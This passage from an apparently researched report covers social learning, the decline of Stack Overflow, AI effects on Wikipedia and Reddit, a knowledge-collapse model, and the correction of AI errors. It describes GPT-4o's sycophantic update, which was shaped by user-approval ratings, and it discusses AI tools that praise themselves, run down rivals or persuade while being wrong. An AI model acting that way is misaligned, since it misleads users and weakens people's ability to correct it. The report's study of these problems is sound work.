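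*On Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Molavi and Jadbabaie, 2011) studies people who average one another's beliefs in a similar way but also make a new observation in every round. It proves that everyone eventually learns the truth if the group's combined observations are enough to identify it and everyone keeps giving some weight to their own observations. The proof would still apply if an AI like the one above joined the group as a member who never observes anything. Early evidence would then have no lasting effect on the group's beliefs, with or without the AI.

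But that could take a long time. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara now give 5% of the weight in each round to a fresh observation. Without AI, their original estimates would make up only a tenth of their opinions after about 45 rounds. This would take about 90 rounds with an AI that keeps half of its last answer, and more than 2,300 with one that keeps 99%. Slow retraining protects people when there is nothing new to learn, but it would also make them very slow to notice that something had changed.

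Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2018), in *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment*, reached a related conclusion about a changing world. To keep up, people must separate recent developments from older information in what others tell them, which is easier when their sources differ in how well informed they are. If many newspapers mix the same mistaken agency report with equally good reporting of their own, readers can't separate out the mistake, however many papers they read. But if some papers do better reporting than others, a careful reader can work out the mistake by comparing them. This is another reason to prefer several AI systems over one, although few readers are likely to be that careful.

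New evidence also may not help if people count old evidence many times over. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2017) analyses a model in which people act one after another, each with new evidence. Each person treats every earlier choice as independent, even though many earlier people were copying others, so a few early mistakes can mislead everyone who follows. Dasaratha and He tested this with 260 groups of 40 people. In groups where each person had a 25% chance of seeing each earlier guess, the last eight people were right 12.6% more often than people who saw no guesses. Where the chance was 75%, the gain was only 5.7%.

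Whether early evidence becomes locked in therefore depends on whether new evidence keeps a steady share of people's attention. It does in Molavi and Jadbabaie's model, but not in Qiu and colleagues', where growing confidence overwhelms it. People could also stop gathering new evidence, a form of knowledge collapse that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model separately in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*.

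### What could test the model

People seem to learn partly by averaging. In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) put 665 Indian villagers and 350 Mexican university students into networks of seven. Each person got a clue about a yes-or-no question, then guessed repeatedly after seeing their contacts' guesses. The researchers estimated, imprecisely, that about 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students reasoned like ideal statisticians, while the rest followed the majority around them. When close-knit groups had agreed on a wrong answer and ideal statisticians would have changed their minds, villagers stuck with it 94.6% of the time and students 30.3%. But participants could share only a yes or a no, which conveys less evidence than the exact estimates people share in DeGroot's model.

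An AI may do more than average beliefs. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports that groups of language models usually reached agreement, but that what they agreed on depended little on their initial opinions and more on the subject and the models' own biases. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) offers a possible explanation, which is that even a small bias in each exchange adds up until the group reaches an extreme, whatever its members first believed. If groups of people and AI behaved the same way, the AI's bias would replace early human evidence instead of locking it in. Every starting point would lead to the same belief, so this would not be path dependence, but it could be worse. Both results come from groups containing only language models, and people with their own evidence might resist the drift.

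Acemoglu and colleagues suggest experiments that vary the AI's training weights. Chandrasekhar and colleagues' design would be a good starting point. Researchers could give each group an AI that reports a weighted average of its members' guesses, and vary the weights and how quickly the AI updates. To test for lock-in, they would also have to take the AI away from some groups and then give all the groups new clues that contradict the first ones. If the groups that had used the AI changed their minds as readily as groups that never had it, the permanence in the model would be a product of its assumptions. If they changed their minds less readily, comparing the groups that kept the AI with those that lost it would show whether the old belief lasts only while people keep using the AI.

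## Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and the supply of human knowledge

New evidence can correct a mistaken belief only if somebody gathers it and puts it where others can find it. Much of this work happens on websites such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. AI systems were trained on these sites and now answer many of the questions that used to bring people there. If the volunteers who write and correct the pages also leave, anyone who later loses faith in AI answers will have less to go back to. People could then find AI hard to give up even if they didn't trust it much.

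Wikipedia loses readers when people get facts from AI Overviews instead, but this does not directly harm its articles, which get worse only if fewer people maintain them. Stack Overflow has clearly lost contributors, whereas the best evidence about Wikipedia concerns its readers.

### The decline of Stack Overflow

Maria del Rio-Chanona and two colleagues measured ChatGPT's early effect on Stack Overflow in a 2024 paper. According to the summary in Kallel and El Louadi's *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), the number of questions on the site fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, relative to similar platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT.

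That fall now looks small. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these totals from the site's public database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

People asked 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, down from 109,120 in November 2022, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). The counts exclude deleted questions, so the true fall is probably steeper.

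AI can't explain all of the decline, because the annual total had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, when moderators began closing more questions and closing them faster. Experts were also leaving at least one sister site before chatbots arrived. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that users with at least 10,000 reputation points wrote 53.5% of accepted answers on Ethereum Stack Exchange in 2020, but only 10.9% in 2022. Still, the much faster fall since 2022 coincided with a rapid increase in programmers' use of AI tools. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) describes surveys in which the share of programmers using these tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025.

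Studies disagree about who left. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compared the years before and after ChatGPT's release. People who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and wrote more answers. Their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's, and other users accepted a smaller share of them. People who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers. The study had no comparison group, so other changes could have contributed. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a study of 24,304 contributors in which those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. But *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which newer users left most and experienced ones stayed active. Perhaps beginners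 were the first to stop asking questions, which gave experts less reason to stay.

The questions that remain are harder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used a language model to grade the difficulty of a sample of questions about the programming language Python. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, and advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The decline in basic questions was concentrated in popular topics, where AI models had the most training data. Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but these percentages are shares of a shrinking total. If they applied to the whole site, the number of advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,000 a month to about 2,000.

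A Stack Overflow executive quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) said that predictions of the site's demise mistake "a change in how people access knowledge" for the loss of the knowledge itself. The site's archive of about 24 million questions is still online, under licences that let anyone copy it. But programming tools change, and when someone solves a new problem in a private chat, nobody else can search for the solution. Kallel and El Louadi point out that some of the reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, so a fall in public posts doesn't show how much less knowledge people are producing.

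A programmer who stopped using AI could still read a forum's archive but might wait a long time for an answer to a new question. On Ethereum Stack Exchange, the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 hours in 2022 to 12.83 hours in 2025. Longer waits make chatbots more attractive, which leaves the forum with even fewer people. This is increasing returns in reverse: the forum becomes less useful as people leave, which makes it harder to stop using AI. Whether the forum would recover if the AI tools disappeared is unknown, since they have remained available.

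### Fewer readers for Wikipedia

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but didn't show them by default in the European Union until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this difference in timing by comparing about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions from December 2023 to December 2024.

Average monthly visits from search engines fell by 15.7% for the English articles after the launch and by 10.8% for the German ones. English articles therefore lost about 5.5% relative to German ones (0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945). A similar comparison with French articles gives a loss of 4.8%. Most of the fall in English visits therefore had some other cause, such as the time of year.

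This method assumes that visits to the English and German articles would otherwise have changed by the same percentage. That was roughly true before the launch, with some differences from month to month. The result also holds if the assumption is moderately wrong.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month. About 40% of its traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers accounted for the entire loss, their visits fell by about 13%. The actual American decline is probably smaller, because Google extended AI Overviews to Britain and India in August 2024.

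None of this shows that Wikipedia lost editors. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that a larger audience encourages people to contribute. They also cite a study of ChatGPT's effect on Wikipedia, which found that articles resembling ChatGPT's answers lost more readers than other articles, but found weaker evidence of a fall in editing. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) fitted a mathematical model to Wikipedia's growth before and after ChatGPT, and concluded that AI-written additions had risen while human contributions had fallen. This inference is weaker evidence than a count of who wrote what. A 5% loss of search visits is also far less severe than Stack Overflow's decline.

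### More comments on Reddit

AI Overviews seem to have increased participation on the discussion site Reddit. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, studied 105,012 Reddit communities, about a third of which mostly post adult content. Google lists adult communities in its ordinary results but doesn't let AI Overviews cite them, so they can serve as a comparison group. After Google extended the overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%.

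Zhang and colleagues think that people who want a fact can stop at the overview, while people who want to hear about others' experiences follow the link to the discussion. They used a language model to classify communities as fact-based or experience-based. The overviews added about 17 comments a day to the average experience-based community and about 8 to the average fact-based one.

Much of this gain disappeared after Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, perhaps because people could ask follow-up questions without leaving Google. By the study's estimates, the gain fell to about 5 comments a day in both kinds of community, so communities based on experience no longer gained more than the others.

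A comment is a contribution as well as a sign of readership, so Reddit gained contributors when Stack Overflow was losing them. But the study found no clear effect on new posts, and it didn't check whether people or AI systems had written the comments. Adult communities are an imperfect comparison because they are much smaller and many mainly share images. The result for comments would no longer be statistically significant if other factors had changed the gap between the two groups by more than 30% of the largest such change before August 2024.

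### A model of knowledge collapse

People might also stop producing shared knowledge because they no longer need to learn things for themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues model this in a separate paper from February 2026, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They use "knowledge collapse" to mean that shared knowledge disappears, not just that it narrows.

The model has two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge helps everyone, such as an understanding of how a disease works. Personal knowledge concerns one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. The two are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. A doctor who knows every symptom but doesn't understand the disease can't treat it, so in the model personal knowledge is worthless on its own:

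value of a decision = chance of getting the general part right × (a + b × chance of getting the personal part right) − cost of effort

Here a and b add up to 1, and b is greater than zero.

Effort produces both personal and general knowledge. A programmer who spends an afternoon on a bug fixes their own program and also learns something about the software that could help others. But the programmer gets almost none of that wider benefit, so they consider only their own program when deciding how hard to work. AI advice supplies the personal knowledge directly. It improves the programmer's decision today but gives them less reason to make an effort, so less general knowledge reaches everyone else.

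General knowledge also goes out of date:

1 / next stock = 1 / (current stock + new knowledge) + drift

The stock measures precision, as confidence does in Qiu and colleagues' model, and drift is how much the world changes each round. If people learn nothing new, the stock shrinks towards zero.

### Why there can be two steady states

When general knowledge is scarce, personal knowledge is worth less, so people make less effort and general knowledge becomes scarcer. Whether this spiral continues depends on the elasticity of effort, roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its benefit falls by 1%.

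Suppose a small stock of knowledge shrinks to a quarter of its size. The amount of new knowledge needed to maintain it falls to about a sixteenth, and the benefit of effort falls by about half. If the elasticity of effort with respect to its benefit is 4, effort falls to (1/2)⁴, or a sixteenth, so the supply of new knowledge falls by the same proportion as the amount needed. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls only to a quarter, and the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 8, effort falls to 1/256, and the stock keeps shrinking. An elasticity above 4 therefore makes collapse a stable outcome. If AI advice isn't too accurate, there can also be a second stable outcome with plenty of knowledge.

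The following example uses a simplified version of the model, with an elasticity of 8 and a drift of 0.1, so that the stock can't exceed 10. The numbers are only illustrative.

| AI advice | Knowledge collapses if the stock is below | Good steady state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Good enough to halve effort at any given stock | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Good enough to cut effort by three quarters | any level | none |

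Better AI advice widens the range of starting points that lead to collapse, because people need more general knowledge before they think effort is worthwhile. Without AI, a community with a knowledge stock of 0.7 grows its stock to 4.6. If the AI that halves effort arrives at that starting point, the stock falls to zero. If the same AI arrives after the stock has passed 0.9, the stock settles at 2.9. The difference between these last two outcomes depends only on when the AI arrives.

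The loss of knowledge can also continue after a community gives up the AI. Suppose a community with a knowledge stock of 4.6 gets the AI that cuts effort by three quarters. If it gives up the AI within about 40 rounds, its knowledge recovers completely. After that, the stock is below 0.5 and keeps falling even without AI, so the loss is locked in whatever people then think of the AI.

With an elasticity this high, the AI halves effort by reducing its benefit by only about 8%, and a reduction of about 11% eliminates the good steady state. Just before that point, people's personal knowledge also gets worse as the AI improves, because they lose more from making less effort than they gain from better advice.

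If the elasticity is below 4, there is no trap, and any stock above zero leads to the same steady state. But more accurate advice still lowers that steady state. In both cases, Acemoglu and colleagues find, under a mild technical condition, that people's long-run welfare peaks at some level of accuracy and falls beyond it.

### Limiting accuracy or sharing more

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who can make AI advice less accurate by adding random errors to it. The best such policy may be to suspend AI advice until general knowledge has recovered, then allow it up to a permanent limit on accuracy. The suspension is unnecessary if general knowledge is already plentiful, and useless if it has fallen so low that it would collapse even without AI (below 0.5 in the example).

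Kallel and El Louadi object that this is politically infeasible. It would also be hard to justify to a patient who got a worse diagnosis today so that doctors would know more in the future. And the regulator would have to know the ideal level of accuracy, which depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

Helping people share what they learn has no such drawback, because in the model better sharing always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples. But the level of AI accuracy that a large community can tolerate without collapse grows only with the logarithm of its size, so going from 100,000 people to a million raises that limit about as much as going from a million to ten million.

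AI can also help people share knowledge. An AI Overview that explains how concussions work spreads general knowledge, which in this model encourages effort. The danger comes from personal advice, such as a chatbot's opinion on whether a particular child needs a doctor. The model is therefore a better description of programmers who ask a chatbot to fix their code than of people who read a summary of a Wikipedia article. Acemoglu and colleagues also analyse an AI that both spreads general knowledge and gives personal advice. They find that general knowledge still vanishes as personal advice becomes extremely accurate, unless sharing improves fast enough to compensate.

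### How likely is a collapse?

Nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, which Kallel and El Louadi consider the model's main weakness. An elasticity above 4 would mean that halving the benefit of learning makes people cut their effort by more than 93%. Questions on Stack Overflow have fallen by more than that, but people can stop posting questions and still learn. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that effort is probably less elastic in professions such as medicine, where doctors must complete years of training however good AI advice becomes.

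People may also put the effort they save into harder problems. Kallel and El Louadi argue that if this work regularly added to public knowledge, the model's central mechanism would fail. The basic model also assumes that AI advice remains just as accurate while general knowledge disappears. If the advice got worse, people would have more reason to learn for themselves, which could slow the decline.

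Another objection is that the model treats everyone in a generation as identical. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins argues that real generations overlap, and that older experts pass on knowledge for reasons that AI doesn't affect, such as helping their apprentices or protecting their reputations. Like grandmothers who help raise children, these experts would keep contributing when younger people stopped.

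A small contribution of this kind could matter a lot. Suppose that, in the example where AI halves effort, some experts add 0.01 to the stock of knowledge in every round, whatever everyone else does. The worst outcome is then a stock of about 0.4 instead of zero. If they add slightly more than 0.014, the trap disappears and even a community that starts with nothing reaches the good steady state. This contribution is only about 1% of the new knowledge needed to maintain that state. But with the AI that cuts effort by three quarters, the same contribution would support a stock of only about 0.4. The objection also depends on experts continuing to share what they know, and the evidence from Stack Overflow on this is mixed.

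AI systems can now produce new general knowledge too. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem about waves that had been open since 1991. Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate part of this objection in an extension on synthetic data, which is data that AI systems generate. They add a fixed amount of AI-produced knowledge in every round, which has the same effect as Robbins's experts. Knowledge can no longer fall to zero, but a society may still end up with much less than it could have had, and more accurate personal advice still increases that shortfall.

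The extension treats the accuracy of AI advice and how much AI discovers as separate quantities, but progress in AI is likely to increase both. The balance probably differs between subjects. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof, so AI could add a lot of reliable knowledge even if people made less effort. A new drug's side effects become known only if somebody notices what happens to patients and reports it.

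## Correcting AI systems and errors already in wide use

Correcting a known mistake means removing it from the systems and texts that repeat it, and how hard this is depends largely on who controls the copies. Google curbed absurd AI Overviews within weeks in 2024, and OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within days in 2025. Replacing GPT-4o altogether took OpenAI six months, because some users fought to keep it. The hardest error to remove has been "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that got into both scientific papers and language models.

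### The AI Overviews errors of May 2024

Within about two weeks of the American launch of Google's AI Overviews in mid-May 2024, people were sharing overviews that recommended eating rocks or using glue to keep cheese on pizza. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained what had happened in the Google blog post *AI Overviews* on 30 May (date from SiliconANGLE's *Google details AI Overviews changes designed to tackle inaccurate content* (2024)).

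Reid blamed the answer about eating rocks on a "data void", a subject on which the web has little good material. Almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and one of the few pages about it was satire that a geological software company had republished. The glue answer came from a joke in a Reddit comment, which was about ten years old according to 9to5Google. In both cases the model summarised its source faithfully, but the mistake was using that source.

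Google made more than a dozen changes. The ones Reid listed mostly affect which pages the system uses and when it answers. They limit satire and advice from forums, detect nonsensical questions, and stop overviews from appearing for some queries, including more health queries. Reid also said that many of the screenshots people shared were fake, and that overviews had broken Google's content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. But those policies cover harmful or obscene material, so the figure doesn't show how often overviews were wrong.

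Google had apparently begun to show fewer AI Overviews before the jokes spread. The analytics firm BrightEdge found overviews on about 27% of the queries it tracked just after launch and on 11% a few days later, according to Android Authority's *Evidence suggests Google scaled back AI Overview search results* (2024). Google declined to release its own figures. By the end of June the share was 7%, and overviews cited Reddit and the question site Quora far less, according to BrightEdge data quoted by Nieman Lab.

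The publicity briefly made one error harder to remove. In June, 9to5Google reported that overviews were recommending glue on pizza again, based on news articles about the original mistake. The Star's *Glue on pizza?* (2024) reports that no overview appeared when Fortune's reporters tried similar searches. Google had probably blocked overviews for those queries, which is quicker than training a system to distinguish bad advice from warnings about it.

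The cutback was temporary, and by 2025 Aral and colleagues were getting overviews for most of their American queries. Audits from 2026 still found many claims that the cited pages didn't support, but there is no comparable audit from May 2024, so it's unclear how much accuracy has improved. Some of the remaining errors, such as a false statement about the path of a spacecraft, are also less conspicuous and don't become jokes on social media, so Google is under less pressure to fix them.

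### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. One of several updates, which OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

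During part of its training, a model writes responses, software scores them using several "reward signals", and the model becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably made the flattery worse.

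OpenAI had no test for flattery before it launched the update. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the figures and released it anyway.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with its new version of GPT‑4o. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company corrected the model for all of them within five days of starting the rollout.

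This correction was unusually easy because OpenAI still had the earlier version and people had spent little time getting used to the new one. But restoring the old model didn't help anyone who had already acted on bad advice, and OpenAI didn't report whether people kept the doubts that the newer one had encouraged.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

The restored GPT-4o still flattered people to some extent. For its successor, GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for flattery and used the scores in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In early trials, GPT-5 flattered free users 69% less often and paying users 75% less often.

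When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a notice period (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). People protested under the hashtag #keep4o. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring the model back for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could select it again. OpenAI also made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" and said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to a post quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's forum.

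The complaints about GPT-5 can be read as resistance to a correction, though some were about quality. Newgas, in *Adam Newgas's Shortform*, writes that OpenAI reduced sycophancy and many users complained and asked for the old model back, and compares the company to a cigarette maker. But Newgas also thinks OpenAI botched the launch. In a post that Willison quotes, Altman admitted that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" for part of the first day because the software that chooses between its models had broken. One Reddit user quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) had relied on GPT-4o for criticism of fiction, and accused GPT-5 of pretending to have read a story.

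Two studies of posts on X found mixed motives. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Among posts that used strong language to describe the change as forced or imposed, 52% talked about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language, but only 31 posts were in the first group.

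For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. Among the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its responses, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. A post could count towards two reasons. These posts came from a self-selected group of 6,270 accounts, so they can't show what most users thought.

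Many protesters said that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by running 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each, with GPT-4o and two newer models. Average empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.7 to 8.8 out of 10. GPT-5-mini, the smallest GPT-5 model available to free users, was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.2 against 8.4) but somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.3 against 9.7). In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

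These results make the protest look partly mistaken, but they are weak evidence against people's own experience. A language model did the scoring, using a tool made by Michael Keeman's company, and nobody has yet checked its scores against those of human experts. The study also didn't measure flattery, which someone who misses a model that always took their side might well call empathy.

The protest probably combined a preference for GPT-4o's style, anger at losing the choice, and some resistance to being flattered less. To separate warmth from flattery, researchers would have to let people use models that differed in only one of them, without saying which was which. The motive made little difference to the success of the correction, because either way OpenAI brought back a model that had just scored nearly three times as high for flattery as its replacement in the company's own test.

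On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT a second time, on 13 February. The company said it had restored the model after the first removal because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It said it had since given newer models more personality and let people adjust their tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Posts about #keep4o peaked around the retirement, but this time OpenAI did not restore the model.

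The 0.1% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't say which users it counted. Only paying subscribers could choose a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. People also had to pick GPT-4o instead of the default, and the Bing experiment found that many people never reconsider a default. Willison notes that many people had earlier used GPT-4o only because it was the default.

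The low figure suggests that most people's use of GPT-4o was not locked in, because they moved when OpenAI changed the default and didn't go back. It doesn't prove that almost everyone preferred the newer models. Leaving was hard for a small group who had built up ways of working with the model or felt attached to it, and many of them thought that nothing else could replace it.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

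No company can withdraw the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. There is no such thing as a vegetative electron microscope, and the phrase seems to have arisen twice by accident (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025, *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*). When somebody digitised papers from the 1950s, the software read across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the other. The phrase appeared again in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. In Farsi, the word for "vegetative" differs by a single dot from the word for "scanning", and scanning electron microscopes are common instruments.

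A Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym pointed out the phrase in November 2022 on PubPeer, a website where people discuss published papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, then searched for it and found more cases. By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, as the likely source. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 still made the error.

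The test prompted the models with a passage from the original paper, which is a very strong hint, so it shows that they had learned the phrase but not how often they would use it unprompted. It also doesn't show that AI put the phrase into most of the 22 papers. The 2017 and 2019 papers came before GPT-3, and fraudulent papers often contain text copied from one another. AI writing tools could explain why the phrase became more common in the 2020s, but nobody has traced it from a model into a particular paper.

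Publishers can correct their own papers, but they have been slow and sometimes unwilling. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reported in February 2025 that Springer Nature had retracted one paper, which had many other problems, and that MDPI had changed "vegetative electron microscopy" to "scanning electron microscopy" in another. Elsevier defended the phrase in one of its journals as short for electron microscopy of "vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. It later issued a correction.

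Correcting every paper wouldn't remove the phrase from models that had already learned it, or from old copies of the web. Common Crawl, an archive of such copies, contains millions of gigabytes, more than most researchers outside large companies can search. AI companies have the resources to search it, but outsiders can't check what they have removed. The GPT-5 system card, for example, describes the training data only as public web content, material from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers.

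A company could delete every document that contains the phrase, but this would also delete the articles explaining that it is nonsense. The glue episode had the same problem, because the warnings repeated the advice. Keeping the articles that explain the error might work better. A model that has learned from them could still complete the old passage with the wrong words, yet describe the phrase correctly when asked about it. The completion test alone would not detect that improvement.

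The Problematic Paper Screener, an automated tool, searches 130 million articles every week for suspicious phrases, including this one. This helps editors catch new cases, but the tool can find only errors that somebody has already noticed.

### Central control as a means of correction

The episodes differ most in how many people had to agree to a correction.

| Error or change | Who could act | Time taken | Resistance | What remained |
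|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd AI Overviews | Google | Weeks | No organised resistance | Less obvious errors |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | OpenAI | About five days | Little time for any to form | Some flattery in the earlier version |
| Replacement of GPT-4o | OpenAI | Six months | Organised protest | An older version for developers |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Each publisher and AI company separately | Unfinished after more than two years | Some publishers defended the phrase | Papers, web copies and trained models |

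When one company runs a system, it can correct a mistake for all users, including those who never hear about it. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and users did not have to download anything or choose a different model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) estimates that the update reduced poor responses by 65–80%.

The same control lets a company spread a mistake just as fast. The flattering update reached ChatGPT's users in two days, and OpenAI hadn't announced it because it expected the change to be subtle. Scientific publishing spreads and corrects errors much more slowly, since no single editor could add a phrase like "vegetative electron microscopy" to every journal or remove it from them all.

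Fast correction also depends on the company noticing a problem and wanting to fix it. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* argues that if Google slows down or reverses course on AI answers, it will do so because that benefits Google. The glue advice embarrassed the company, so fixing it served both Google and its users. But people may enjoy flattery. Users' approval helped the April update get through testing, and their pressure later brought back the more flattering model. A company that follows its users' reactions may therefore be slower to correct errors they like than errors they find ridiculous.

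Outsiders can act as a check on a system only if they can examine it. A chemist with no official role was able to expose the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" because anyone could read the papers that contain it, and they still can. GPT-4o is now harder to study. Wu reports that OpenAI removed the continually updated version from its service for developers in February 2026, and that the latest fixed version still available dates from November 2024. Researchers outside the company can therefore no longer run new tests on the version of GPT-4o that people protested to keep.

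## Trust lock-in and the very long run

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, thinks that misplaced trust in an information tool could matter for a very long time, perhaps for as long as civilisation lasts. By comparison, OpenAI needed six months to retire one chatbot model, and people paid to use Bing for two days were often still using it two months later. Delays of that length seem unlikely to matter in a century. The case for much longer effects has two parts: why people might keep trusting a poor tool for years, and why some decisions people make this century might never be undone.

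### The argument for trust lock-in

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden, is about tools that help people work out what is true, such as forecasting systems and fact-checkers. They expect AI to do more and more of the work of building such tools, so that anyone with enough computing power could soon build strong ones quickly. The hard part would then be getting people to trust the right ones. Their worry comes down to four steps:

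1. People adopt tools they trust, and tools that many people use gain more trust.
2. The tools that win trust early may not deserve it.
3. A trusted tool can praise itself and run down its rivals, and its owner has a commercial reason to let it.
4. A poor tool could therefore keep people's trust even after better ones exist.

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden point out that the first step is normally harmless, because most widely trusted tools are trusted for good reasons. It becomes a problem only when combined with the second.

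They describe two ways this could happen. Someone with an agenda might build a tool that looks neutral but manipulates its users, as a government could by launching a fact-checker that is accurate about everything except the government. Or a mediocre tool might come first, which they consider less sinister but perhaps more likely. But a mediocre tool can improve, and its owner, unlike the owner of a manipulative tool, wants to improve it. Google and OpenAI both fixed embarrassing errors without losing their users. A tool that wins trust before it deserves it does little lasting harm if it comes to deserve it later.

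Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden treat "epistemic misalignment", in which a powerful tool steers people away from the truth without anyone detecting it, as a separate risk. If developers can't check which of a tool's answers are right, they have to train it on something else, such as whether people found an answer helpful, and it gets better at that instead. In philosophy, for example, people can tell at once whether an explanation of consciousness is satisfying, but not whether it is correct, so training on their approval could produce an AI that is very persuasive and often wrong. Developers could have a second AI score the answers, but the second AI's mistakes might then compound in the first.

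In trust lock-in, a better tool exists and an informed person could recognise it. With epistemic misalignment, every available tool might share the same fault, so switching between them wouldn't help.

### Do AI systems recommend themselves?

The third step in the argument is new because an AI system, unlike a typewriter, could advise its user against switching to a different one. Researchers have started to test this step.

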